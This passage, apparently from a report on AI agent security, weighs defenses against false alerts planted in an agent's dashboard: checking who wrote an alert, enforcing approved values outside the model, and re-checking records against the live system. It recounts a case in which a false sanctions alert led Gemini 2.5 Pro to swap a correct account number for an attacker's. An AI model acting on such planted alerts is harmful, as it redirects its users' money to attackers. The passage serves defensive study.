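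The rule Louck and colleagues propose could also require a check of who wrote the alert and whether that person or system is allowed to make claims about the record. This would stop an outsider's alert if the dashboard reliably logged who wrote each one. The alert would still pass if the company treated everything on the dashboard as a statement from its compliance team.

Enforcement outside the model would allow the report, because the agent had permission to write one. Such enforcement would help if the agent later tried to change the record to match the false alert, since the software could refuse any value not on an approved list. It could not stop the vice president from delaying work because of the report.

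The false sanctions alert in ClawSafety led Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace a correct account number with the attacker's. A payment service that accepted only approved accounts would have refused any payment to the attacker's account, even though the model had acted on the alert. Enforcement outside the model works best when false advice leads to an action whose details software can check.

The most direct protection against the false mismatch would be to compare the record with the live system again. The scaffold could require this before any mismatch goes into a report. The check would take extra time and need a route to the live system that the attacker couldn't alter, but it would test directly whether the mismatch exists.
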